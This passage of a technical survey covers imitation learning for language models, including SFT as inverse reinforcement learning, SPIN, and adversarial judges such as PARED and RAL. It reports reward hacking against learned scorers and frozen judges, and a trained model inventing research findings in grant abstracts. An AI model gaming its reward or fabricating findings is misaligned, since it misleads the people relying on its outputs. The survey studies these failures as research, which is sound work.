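The derivation showing that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) learns a reward for every token as well as a policy is mathematically correct, but it depends on several assumptions. The finished response must have a value of zero, and the discount factor γ must be 1. With a lower γ throughout, the same steps give an SFT loss that weights token t by γᵗ. The objective must also omit the penalty on large rewards that IQ-Learn normally includes.

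The reward is also less definite than claimed. Suppose the only possible tokens after "The color of the sky is" are "blue", with a logit of 2, and "grey", with a logit of 0. Adding 10 to both logits leaves the probabilities and the SFT loss unchanged, but it raises the implied reward for "blue" by 10 and lowers the reward for the preceding "is" by 10. SFT therefore cannot determine how to divide the reward between "is" and "blue".

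Any language model, even a bad one, implies a reward in this sense. The model is already the best policy for that reward with the entropy bonus, so exact reinforcement learning on it would leave the model unchanged. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in an inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. But this theorem assumes a strongly convex penalty on rewards. Their equivalence with SFT holds only without such a penalty, so the theorem doesn't cover a reward extracted from an ordinary SFT model.

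Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues kept a penalty in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If the penalty is on squared rewards, the loss for each token becomes

−log π(a | s) + λ · [ Q(s, a) − γ V(next state) ]²

The second part is a temporal-difference term, which compares value estimates at successive steps. The model can no longer shift its logits freely, because the shift by 10 above would now raise the loss. The term also makes the loss on one token depend on the model's logits for the next. Setting λ to zero gives SFT again. The method needs only the fixed demonstrations and no newly generated text. According to the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, which Wulfmeier co-wrote, it reached high task performance while keeping responses more diverse than SFT did. This would suit tasks where a developer wants several different good answers.

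### Training on the recovered reward

Li and colleagues put the reward they read out of an SFT model to use. As described earlier, rewarding tokens by their log-probability favours short responses, so they subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

The SFT model then writes new responses to the training prompts. For each token, the program adds up r̂ from that token to the end of the response and changes the token's probability in proportion to the sum.

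Such a reward can pick out an individual error. In one of their examples, a problem about Eliza's overtime pay, they changed the multiplier in a correct solution from 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens changed little.

For the main test, the researchers ran SFT on four pretrained models with 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a public dataset of responses written mostly by language models. They then continued training on the same prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each version won against the SFT model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. "Reward at the end" means that the model received the same total reward, but all of it at the last token.

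| Model | Reward at every token | Reward at the end | SPIN | Every token, no checkpoint subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5 | 60.3 | 53.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2 | 54.6 | 51.4 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 40.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9 | 58.0 | 54.7 | 48.1 |

MT-Bench scores rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points over SFT. Giving the reward at every token made a large difference only for Mistral.

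The last column is the most revealing one for the theory. The derivation leads to log π_SFT as the reward, yet training on it without the checkpoint made the models worse than SFT in 11 of 12 comparisons across three benchmarks. The improvement depends on the subtraction. Summed over a response, r̂ measures how much the second half of SFT raised the response's probability. With a KL penalty of weight λ for moving away from the SFT model, the ideal policy is proportional to

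π_SFT(y | x) · [ π_SFT(y | x) / π_half(y | x) ]^(1/λ)

In other words, training continues in the direction SFT was already taking. This can help if SFT was improving the model and stopped early, but it would amplify any bad habit the model was acquiring. Li and colleagues found that a checkpoint near the halfway point worked best. Early checkpoints give large, noisy rewards, and late ones differ too little from the final model.

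In another comparison, they kept the values V computed from the SFT model's logits instead of eliminating them, and win rates fell by about 2 to 9 points. They attribute this to noise in the values, which we should expect if SFT doesn't determine the level of the logits.

Their guarantee that training on r̂ improves the true reward is too weak to explain the results. It subtracts 2H times the largest error in any token's reward, where H is the response length. If a perfect response earns a total reward of 1, an error of 0.01 in a 500-token response is enough to subtract 10.

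### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines the reward step and the policy step. In round t, the current model π_t writes a response y′ to each prompt. The next model is the one that minimises

−log σ( β log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − β log(π(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x)) )

where y is the demonstration. This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the winner and the model's own response as the loser. The new model then writes the losing responses for the next round and replaces π_t as the reference. "Self-play" refers to a game in which one player tries to tell demonstrations from generated responses and the other tries to generate responses that pass for demonstrations. Both players are versions of the same language model.

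A short calculation shows where SPIN runs out of things to learn. At the start of a round, π equals π_t and both log ratios are zero. The gradient of the loss is then

−(β/2) · [ ∇ log π(y | x) − ∇ log π(y′ | x) ]

The second term averages to zero over the model's own responses because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. This leaves β/2 times the SFT gradient, so every round of SPIN begins in the same direction as SFT. SPIN can still improve a typical SFT model, since developers usually stop SFT before the model fits the demonstrations completely. But once the model's responses follow the same distribution as the demonstrator's, winners and losers no longer differ on average, so SPIN can at best copy the demonstrator.

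Training can also fail well before that point. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral with SPIN, the model's MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.16 in the first round and fell to 3.29 in the second. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39.88% before SPIN to 24.79% after two rounds. They attribute such instability to the difference between the training pairs and what the model writes as it changes.

The DPO loss has a weakness that could contribute. In an example from the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, the starting model gives two responses with equal probability and never gives a third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. The loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, however the remaining probability is divided between the first and third. A model can therefore minimize the loss by moving probability to text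 that is neither a demonstration nor anything it wrote before. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty cannot do this, because the penalty is infinite for a response that the starting model never gives.

The collapse is not inevitable. In experiments by Li and colleagues, SPIN beat SFT with all four models, winning 51% to 59% of comparisons. Zeng and colleagues were also running SPIN as a competitor to their own method.

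### Assuming a simple rule for correctness

All these methods aim for a policy that reproduces the demonstrations, whereas Joshi and colleagues aim only for answers as good as the demonstrator's. They assume that the rule that determines which answers are correct belongs to a limited set 𝓡, rather than that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a limited set Π. For example, a teacher's marking scheme may be simple even if nobody could predict the exact words of a good student's essay.

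A small example shows how likelihood training can then fail. Suppose users ask for measurements, and there are two possible rules: either only metric answers are acceptable, or both metric and imperial answers are. The first rule is true, and all demonstrations are metric. The learner chooses among all policies that give only acceptable answers under at least one of the rules. One of these policies gives metric answers to the training questions and imperial answers to all others. It fits the demonstrations perfectly, so maximum likelihood may select it. If nearly all future questions are new, nearly all its answers will be wrong. A real language model would probably continue to answer in metric because it generalises between similar prompts, but maximum likelihood does not require this.

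Restricting the policies does not solve the problem. Joshi and colleagues also consider a set with just one policy per rule, which gives equal probability to every answer the rule accepts. Suppose a single question has 20 possible answers. The true rule accepts answer 1 and answers 11 to 20, a false rule accepts answers 1 to 10, and the demonstrator always gives answer 1. The false rule's policy gives that answer with probability 1/10 and the true rule's policy with probability 1/11, so maximum likelihood selects the false rule however many demonstrations there are. The selected policy is right only 10% of the time.

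Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that gives every rule a starting weight of 1. For each training question, it adds up the weights of the rules that accept each answer and gives the answer with the highest total. It then receives the demonstration and updates the weights.

| Does the rule accept the demonstration? | Does it accept the learner's answer? | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Zero |
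| Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| Yes | No | Doubled |

In both examples above, some answer is acceptable under either rule, and the learner gives that answer from the beginning.

The learner can make only a limited number of mistakes, even though nobody tells it whether its answers are correct. It chooses the answer with the most weight behind it, so the rules that accept only the demonstration have no more total weight than those that accept only the learner's answer. The first group's weights double and the second group's drop to zero, so the total weight never rises above its starting value, |𝓡|. The true rule accepts every demonstration and rejects every mistaken answer, so its weight doubles with each mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the total, so M is at most log₂|𝓡|. With a million possible rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions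 it answers. A plain majority vote among the rules that fit the data so far could make almost as many mistakes as there are rules.

To answer new questions, the learner picks one of its past sets of weights at random and uses that. With m demonstrations, all of them correct, the probability of a wrong answer is at most

( 16 log|𝓡| + 12 log(2/δ) ) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million rules, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.7%. The bound does not depend on how many answers are possible or how many are correct. For demonstrators who sometimes make mistakes, a gentler update gives a guarantee that shrinks more slowly with m.

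Joshi and colleagues argue that a learner cannot identify the true rule from demonstrations alone, and that learning to answer well is an easier problem. Like the two-level procedure, their method alternates between finding rewards that distinguish the demonstrator from the current policy and improving the policy on those rewards. But they regard these rewards as training tools and do not claim that they describe what the demonstrator valued. If they are right, a developer should be wary of reusing an inferred reward to judge responses unlike those in its training data.

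This result is theoretical and has not yet been tested on language models. A direct implementation needs memory and time proportional to the number of rules, and a reward model with N parameters of 32 bits each can represent up to 2³²ᴺ of them. The learner must also search all possible responses for the one with the most weight. Joshi and colleagues expect that practical approximations exist, but leave open which set of rules to use and how to use a pretrained model's existing knowledge.

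## Training against a judge that tells model from demonstrator

Adversarial imitation gets its reward from a classifier that distinguishes demonstrations from the model's own responses. This judge, usually called the discriminator in the literature, estimates the probability that a response came from the demonstrator, and the language model trains to raise that estimate. The method can minimise reverse KL even when the developer has only the text of the demonstrations. Its main weakness is that the judge can learn to identify who wrote a response without learning to assess its quality.

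### How a judge supplies the missing probability

Suppose the judge receives equal numbers of demonstrations and model responses to the same prompts. Its output D(y | x) is the estimated probability that response y is a demonstration, and it trains to maximise

average over demonstrations of log D(y | x) + average over the model's responses of log(1 − D(y | x))

A single response y contributes π_D(y | x) · log D + π(y | x) · log(1 − D) to this sum. The derivative with respect to D is π_D/D − π/(1 − D), which is zero at

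D(y | x) = π_D(y | x) / ( π_D(y | x) + π(y | x) )

The best possible judge therefore gives 0.75 to a response that the demonstrator writes three times as often as the model does. Its log-odds are

log D − log(1 − D) = log π_D(y | x) − log π(y | x)

The average of the right-hand side over the model's responses is −KL(π ‖ π_D), so raising this average lowers the reverse KL. Sun's March 2024 note gives the objective as a minimisation, which would push the model away from the demonstrator. The main text of the later paper by Sun and van der Schaar has the correct sign.

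The example used earlier for on-policy distillation shows what the judge recovers. It treats each answer about the sky as a single token.

| Answer | Demonstrator | Model | D | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) | log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | +0.59 | 1.03 | −0.44 |
| green | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.03 | −3.40 | 0.03 | −3.43 |
| grey | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.80 | 0.37 | −1.17 |

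The log-odds equal the rewards that on-policy distillation computed from the teacher's probabilities. The last two columns show rewards that other methods use, and D itself can also serve as the reward. All of these rank the answers in the same order, so best-of-n sampling selects the same response with any of them. In reinforcement learning, however, the log-odds and log D can fall without limit, so one response with D near 0 can dominate an update, whereas D stays between 0 and 1.

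The judge has to keep training alongside the model. Against the fixed judge in the table, the model would get the most reward by answering "blue" every time, although the demonstrator does so only 90% of the time. Once the model always answers "blue", a retrained judge gives that answer a D of 0.47 and gives "grey" a D near 1, which pushes the model back toward answering "grey" some of the time.

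### From images to text

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. In a GAN, one network generates samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon adapted the idea to imitation in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, the judge compares the policy's state-action pairs with the demonstrator's, and the policy is trained with reinforcement learning.

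The original GAN procedure is difficult to apply to text because tokens are discrete. An image generator can follow the judge's gradient by changing each pixel slightly, but a token can only be swapped for another token. Language models therefore have to be trained on sampled responses, with the judge's output as the reward. Researchers tried this from about 2017 with recurrent networks and small pretrained models. Sun and van der Schaar report that TextGAIL, which Qingyang Wu and colleagues published in 2021, did better than supervised learning, but they describe adversarial training in general as unstable and computationally demanding.

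### Marks of origin

A judge needs only a reliable difference between the two sources, and the most reliable difference may have nothing to do with quality. Suppose 95% of the demonstrator's responses open with "Certainly", compared with 5% of the model's. Suppose also that the demonstrator is correct 90% of the time and the model 60%, independently of the opening. The log-odds for two kinds of response are

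wrong, with "Certainly": log(0.10/0.40) + log(0.95/0.05) = 1.56
correct, without it: log(0.90/0.60) + log(0.05/0.95) = −2.54

Even the best possible judge scores the wrong answer much higher, because the score correctly measures how much likelier the response is under the demonstrator than under the model. Continued training can help, because once the model adopts the demonstrator's opening, correctness is the main difference left. The judge has to be updated as well, since a fixed judge would keep rewarding the opening.

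Sun and van der Schaar expected this problem because their demonstrations came from GPT-4 and their models were much smaller. The judge might respond to GPT-4's choice of verbs or its formatting. They proposed leaving the demonstrations out of the judge's training data. They ran SFT on the demonstrations, then trained the judge to tell the SFT model's outputs from the initial model's. Both sets of outputs come from nearly the same network, so they differ mainly in what SFT changed.

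They compared four scorers by best-of-n sampling from the SFT model. One, a conventional reward model trained on human preferences, was the reference. The table shows the other three on the Harmless task, with average scores from the separate "golden" reward model. The last column shows how often the selected response beat the SFT model's deterministic response.

| Scorer prefers | Over | Score, n = 2 | Score, n = 50 | Win rate, n = 50 |
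|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model's outputs | Initial model's outputs | 1.90 | 2.33 | 80.5% |
| Demonstrations | Initial model's outputs | 1.69 | 1.33 | 19.3% |
| Demonstrations | SFT model's outputs | 1.66 | 1.31 | 16.7% |

Both scorers trained on demonstrations made the responses worse, increasingly so as n grew. This is reward hacking, in which optimising a proxy lowers the quality it was meant to represent. GPT-4's own responses averaged 1.70, so selecting responses that really resembled GPT-4's should not have led to scores near 1.3. SPIN, which also uses demonstrations as the winning responses, stayed slightly below plain SFT on this task.

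The successful scorer is less mysterious than it looks. Since both of its sources are known models, the ideal judge has a formula:

r(x, y) = log π_SFT(y | x) − log π_init(y | x)

This is the implicit reward of the SFT model. Using it directly gave an average of 2.38 at n = 50, slightly above the trained scorer, but required keeping extra language models in memory. Like the reward Li and colleagues computed from two SFT checkpoints, both scores are higher for outputs that show more of what SFT taught, including any bad habits.

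Sun and van der Schaar then used GPT-4 to compare the selected responses with plain SFT responses. They ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if GPT-4 chose the same response both times.

| Task | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Helpful | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |

The margins are large, although GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations and may favour responses that resemble its own.

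They describe this as a stress test at a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the SFT model (a nat is the unit of divergence with natural logarithms). Best-of-n cannot have reached that distance with the sample sizes they name. If u is a response's rank as a fraction between 0 and 1, the best of n has density n · uⁿ⁻¹ instead of 1. The average of log(n · uⁿ⁻¹) under that density is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

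This gives 2.9 nats for n = 50 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, the largest n in the paper. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per prompt. The comparison therefore put less optimization pressure on the scorer than the description suggests, and reward hacking usually gets worse with more pressure.

### Judges that train alongside the model

When the judge is trained alongside the model, it can stop relying on a difference once the model has removed it. Joint training can also be used for distillation. Tianzhu Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to tell a teacher's responses from a student's and used its verdicts to train the student. Unlike on-policy distillation, this doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities or a vocabulary shared by the two models, but it relies on a learned estimate instead of exact probabilities.

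RARO, which Locke Cai and colleagues introduced in the same year, trains reasoning models from demonstrations without a program to check the answers. One language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy writes an answer, and the critic compares it with the demonstrator's and either picks the better one or declares a tie. GRPO trains both roles on rewards derived from these verdicts. The tie option means the critic doesn't have to guess when two answers are equally good. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* that RARO's accuracy stayed below that of reinforcement learning with a checking program.

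### A judge with readable features

A developer can also limit the information the judge receives. PARED, a method from Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal's *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), reduces every response to eight numbers. Two are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from a fixed 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, five describe the mixture of topics, and one is length. The judge is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 weights that a person can read. The reward is log D. During training, PARED repeatedly refits the judge to a mixture of the initial data and the model's recent responses.

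Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, answering each prompt once for adults and once for children. Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,000 of these demonstrations, with a separate judge for each audience. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the trained model to the original, excluding ties.

| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting from the SFT model |
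|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | – |
| DPO, demonstrations as winners | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED improved on SFT when it started from the SFT model, so SFT had not learned everything useful from the demonstrations. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED also beat SFT from either starting point. But its ratings come from a larger model and add information about quality that the demonstrations do not contain. Training on the ratings alone did as well as PARED when starting from the original model, and much better when starting from a Gemma model after SFT (75.9% against 61.8%).

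Restricting the judge's features did not stop it from detecting whether a response came from the model or the demonstrator. In a preliminary test, it separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from a smaller OpenAI model's responses with an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a random demonstration scores above a random model response, so 0.5 is chance.) When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the audience instructions and one without, the AUC fell to 0.676. Much of the 0.875 therefore reflects which model wrote the response. The response this judge picked as the best of 16 beat a random choice only 58% of the time.

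The readable weights helped explain a failure. In one run, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the judge once and froze it. It gave positive weight to length, and the model's responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end the AUC was 0.076, meaning the judge nearly always rated the model's responses as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. With regular refitting, responses stayed near 650 tokens, and the win rate was 85.8%, compared with 58.1% for the frozen judge. Removing length from the features worked about as well, with win rates of 83.7% for the frozen judge and 84.6% for the refitted one, but it requires knowing which feature to remove.

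### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

Bou and colleagues use a full language model as the judge. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), trains a reasoning model on prompts paired with final answers only. Each round has these steps:

1. For each prompt x, the model writes several responses, each consisting of reasoning z and a final answer y.
2. A program checks the format. A malformed response earns zero and does not go to the judge, which keeps stray reasoning out of the judge's input.
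3. The judge reads x and y but never z. It outputs a single token, A for a demonstrated answer or B for a generated one, and D(x, y) is the probability it gives to A.
4. The model's reward is D(x, y). GRPO applies the reward to the reasoning and the answer together, with a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model.
5. The judge trains on the demonstrated and generated answers as an ordinary classifier.

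Hiding the model's reasoning from the judge helps when the demonstrations include no reasoning. A judge that saw the reasoning could identify every generated response by its presence. When only the answers are judged, the model can learn any reasoning that leads to answers like the demonstrated ones.

In step 5, the program skips the judge's update if the judge's recent accuracy exceeds a threshold (90% for multiplication, 75% for several other tasks), but only for a limited number of rounds in a row. A judge that recognises every generated answer gives them all nearly the same low reward, so the model cannot learn from the rewards which attempts were better.

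To test whether a judge can learn correctness, Bou and colleagues chose tasks whose answers a program could check, but did not give RAL that program. In Countdown-Code, the model solves Countdown's number puzzles by editing a small Python file. In the chemistry task, it converts SMILES, a text notation for molecules, into a chemical formula. Another task is multiplication. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplication and chemistry scores are accuracies, while the Countdown-Code score includes some credit for failed attempts.

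| Training | Four-digit multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the answers | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| Checking program as reward | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| RAL, judge the size of the model | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9% | 87.8% | 81.6% |

The larger judges had 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other tasks. With them, RAL did about as well as with the checking program on the first two tasks and better in chemistry. Bou and colleagues suggest that the judges helped more in chemistry because they may still score the closest attempt highest when every attempt in a group is wrong. The program gives all of those attempts the same reward, so GRPO gets no learning signal from them. Consistent with this explanation, the judges' scores fell as numerical error rose, and the relationship was stronger for larger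 judges.

These results are impressive, but they are weaker evidence for learning from demonstrations alone than the paper's title suggests. The judge's prompt for multiplication describes the demonstrated answers as exact products, and its prompt for Countdown-Code lists the rules of the game. The judge had also learned some arithmetic in pretraining. In addition, the RAL runs were longer than the runs that used the checking program.

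The comparison with SFT is also uneven. Bou and colleagues tested the SFT models with reasoning switched off, so the 0.5% measures how well a small model multiplies four-digit numbers without working through the steps. A fairer comparison would be with the Self-Taught Reasoner, which lets the model reason before it answers. In chemistry, where reasoning mattered less, SFT was the best method by a wide margin.

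### Grant abstracts

RAL is more useful where no program can check the answer. Bou and colleagues first tested it on biomedical abstracts, with a prompt that asked only for a plausible research abstract. A frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 made a poor judge, although it was told that the real abstracts were biomedical. The model found a topic that Haiku accepted, and 125 of 128 final abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept training, the model learned to write varied biomedical abstracts, although its prompt didn't mention the field.

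They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), given only the titles. The judge had 235 billion parameters. Its training data included the model's earlier outputs so that it would still recognize them, and the rewards came from a running average of its parameters. For evaluation, people who had or were studying for a biomedical doctorate saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and tried to pick the generated one. Five commercial language models did the same. The table shows how often the people and models were wrong; random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

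| Writer of the generated abstract | Human experts wrong | Language models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B after RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| Qwen3-32B after SFT | not tested | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The advantage over SFT, 35% against 4%, is the clearest evidence for the adversarial objective, because both methods used the same kind of demonstrations on a task with no single right answer. The commercial models were given only a prompt, so their low scores mainly reflect unfamiliarity with the style of NIH abstracts. The human result for RAL has a 9-point margin of error, so the improvement over the untrained model is uncertain.

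### What a judge at chance can certify

If the best possible judge can only guess, the model's responses follow the same distribution as the demonstrator's. Real judges are limited, and their failure to find a difference certifies less. Take any yes-or-no property of a response, such as whether it contains a factual error, and suppose a judge can recognise it. On equal numbers of demonstrations and model responses, a judge that uses only this property is right with probability

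½ + ½ · |rate among demonstrations − rate among model responses|

So if no judge of a certain kind exceeds 51% accuracy, the two rates differ by at most 2 percentage points for every property that this kind of judge can recognise. The difference has no such limit for other properties. In RAL's multiplication task with the small judge, about 14% of the products were still wrong at the end of training, so a judge that could multiply would have been right about 57% of the time.

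Rare failures also barely affect the judge's average accuracy. If one model response in a thousand is dangerous and none of the demonstrations are, detecting every dangerous response raises the judge's accuracy from 50% to only 50.05%.

Wiliński and colleagues show that PARED's judge can do no better than chance exactly when the averages of its features, their squares and their products are the same for both sources, even if the responses differ in every other way. In practice, the features could differ even when the judge was near chance. When training started from the SFT model, the judge's AUC rose only from 0.52 to 0.54, while a more sensitive measure of the distance between the two sets of features tripled. The model's win rate rose over the same run, so closer matching of these features cannot explain the improvement.

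Human experts could not pick out RAL's grant abstracts, but language models still did so 65% of the time. In every RAL experiment the judge was at least as large as the model being trained, and judges of equal size did worse than larger ones in all three tasks with checkable answers. A developer aligning the largest available model would have no larger judge to use, and human reviewers may miss differences that another model can find.

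After RAL, the model's grant abstracts cited preliminary findings to motivate their hypotheses, as real abstracts do. The real applicants had done experiments, but the model had only a title, so it invented the findings. An invented finding can have the same wording as a real one, so even a perfect judge may be unable to tell them apart if it reads only the title and the abstract. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the model and the judge, which would let the judge reject an abstract that contradicts them.

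## Whether an imitator stays within its demonstrator's behaviour and ability

An exact copy of a demonstrator cannot exceed it, and is safe if the demonstrator is trustworthy. People often say the same of imitators in general, but developers rarely train or use an exact copy. The general claims assume that a good imitator does what its demonstrator would do. RAL's grant abstracts cast doubt on that assumption, since the real applicants had findings to report and the model invented its own.

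### The argument for a ceiling

Sun and van der Schaar's 2025 survey gives the usual reason to expect that an imitator won't surpass its demonstrator. A learner trained only on recorded behaviour cannot find out what happens when it acts differently. Its policy stays within the range of actions in the data, which can keep it from improving on those actions.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this claim. Suppose that k demonstrators answer prompts, with a random one answering each time, and that the model fits the resulting data perfectly. Its policy is then the average of theirs:

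π(y | x) = ( π₁(y | x) + … + π_k(y | x) ) / k

The model's expected reward is averaged over the demonstrators in the same way, so the model can do better than the weakest demonstrator but not the best. If three people answer 60%, 70% and 80% of questions correctly, the model scores 70%.

The proof assumes that the model samples at temperature 1, using the probabilities it learned, and that each demonstrator is equally likely to answer any prompt. People tend to write about what they know, and this alone can let a model outperform every demonstrator. For example, a doctor and a lawyer who are always right in their own field and guess among ten answers in the other's would each score 55% on an even mix of questions. If each answers only questions in their own field, a model that copies them exactly would score 100% on the same mix.

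### Averaging out errors

Lowering the temperature can also let a model outperform its demonstrators. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 at τ = 0.5, and at τ = 0.1 the first answer gets more than 99%. Near zero, the model almost always gives its demonstrators' most common answer, which amounts to a majority vote.

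Suppose 11 demonstrators each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. A model sampling at temperature 1 is also right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are:

Σ C(11, j) · 0.7ʲ · 0.3¹¹⁻ʲ, summed from j = 6 to 11 ≈ 0.92

With three demonstrators, the majority is right 78% of the time. If all 11 learned from the same textbook and make the same mistakes, voting does not improve accuracy. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. If a popular misconception leaves each demonstrator with a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 11 is right 25% of the time.

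To test the idea, the researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human chess games from the website Lichess. They excluded games by players rated above a limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500 depending on the model. Each game was given as a string of characters, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers rated each model based on 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

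At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the ratings in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random blunders, but that players rated 1500 differ from those rated 2000 in more than their random errors. As a rough check, they measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variety in the datasets with higher rating limits.

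The gain came from relatively few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model's rate of choosing Stockfish's preferred move rose from 23% to 30%. This fits the blunder explanation, because one terrible move can lose an otherwise well-played game.

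Low temperatures also improved several language models' answers to reading comprehension questions. This shows that removing random errors helps with text, but the experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the models produce novel solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Imitating selected outputs

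A developer can also raise the ceiling by choosing which outputs to imitate. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect this practice to reinforcement learning. Let π_ref be the source of the responses, which may be people or a model, and let R be 1 for responses that pass a filter and 0 for the rest. The expected reward of a new model π can be written as an average over the source's responses:

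J(π) = average over π_ref's responses of [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] · R(y)

No number u is smaller than 1 + log u. Applying this to the ratio gives

J(π) ≥ average over π_ref's responses of R(y) · log π(y | x) + a constant

The average on the right is the SFT objective on the responses that passed the filter. SFT on filtered data therefore maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective that uses the filter as its reward.

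Qin and Springenberg illustrate the bound with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever does so half the time. Suppose the source pulls each lever equally often. Half of the left pulls fail and are dropped, so two thirds of the remaining pulls are of the right lever.

| Chance of pulling right | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the source) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
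| 0.67 (after SFT on successes) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −∞ |

The bound is exact at the start and loosens as the model moves away from the source. In the lever example, SFT stops at a two-thirds chance of pulling right because some left pulls succeeded and the model has to imitate those too. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly says that training without negative examples limits progress until the model generates new data. If the new model generates new data and the developer filters again, the chance of pulling right rises to 80%, then to 89% after another round.

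Importance-weighted SFT gets some of this benefit without new samples. It multiplies the loss on each response by q(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), where q is a slightly older copy of the model in training. If q pulls right two thirds of the time, each successful right pull gets a weight of 4/3 and each left pull 2/3. The new target is then to pull right 80% of the time, the same as after a second round. Over hundreds of tokens, these ratios can become extreme, so the method clips them. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* derives the same weighted objective and notes that q has to stay fixed when computing the gradient. Qin and Springenberg report that importance-weighted SFT scores 66.7% on AIME 2024, better than ordinary SFT on the same data.

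The improvement depends on the filter. If p(y) is the chance that response y passes, an exact imitator of the passing responses has a success rate of

average of p + (variance of p) / (average of p)

where both are taken over the source's responses. For the levers this is 0.75 + 0.0625/0.75, or 0.83. If every response is equally likely to pass, the variance is zero and imitation adds nothing. If the filter rewards a confident tone, the same procedure produces a more confident model, whether or not it is more often right.

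If every round fits perfectly, the policy after n rounds is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · p(y)ⁿ. This is the ideal RLHF solution given earlier, with reward log p(y) and β = 1/n. Samineni and colleagues reached a similar equivalence starting from reinforcement learning, by reducing GRPO to supervised learning on responses labelled good or bad.

A filter can only keep responses that the source produces. Within that limit, how far the model can exceed its source depends on how accurately the selector picks out better responses. The selector can be an inferred reward or a person who could not have written the response. Whether the model has exceeded the demonstrator depends on who counts as the demonstrator. A model trained on the best tenth of a contractor's answers may do better than the contractor on average without writing anything the contractor could not.

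### The case for safety, and two objections

If a careful person would never turn off a safety alarm, neither would an exact copy of that person. The copy has no reward to exploit, and people have experience of how careful people behave. Imitation therefore looks safer than optimising a reward that may be badly specified.

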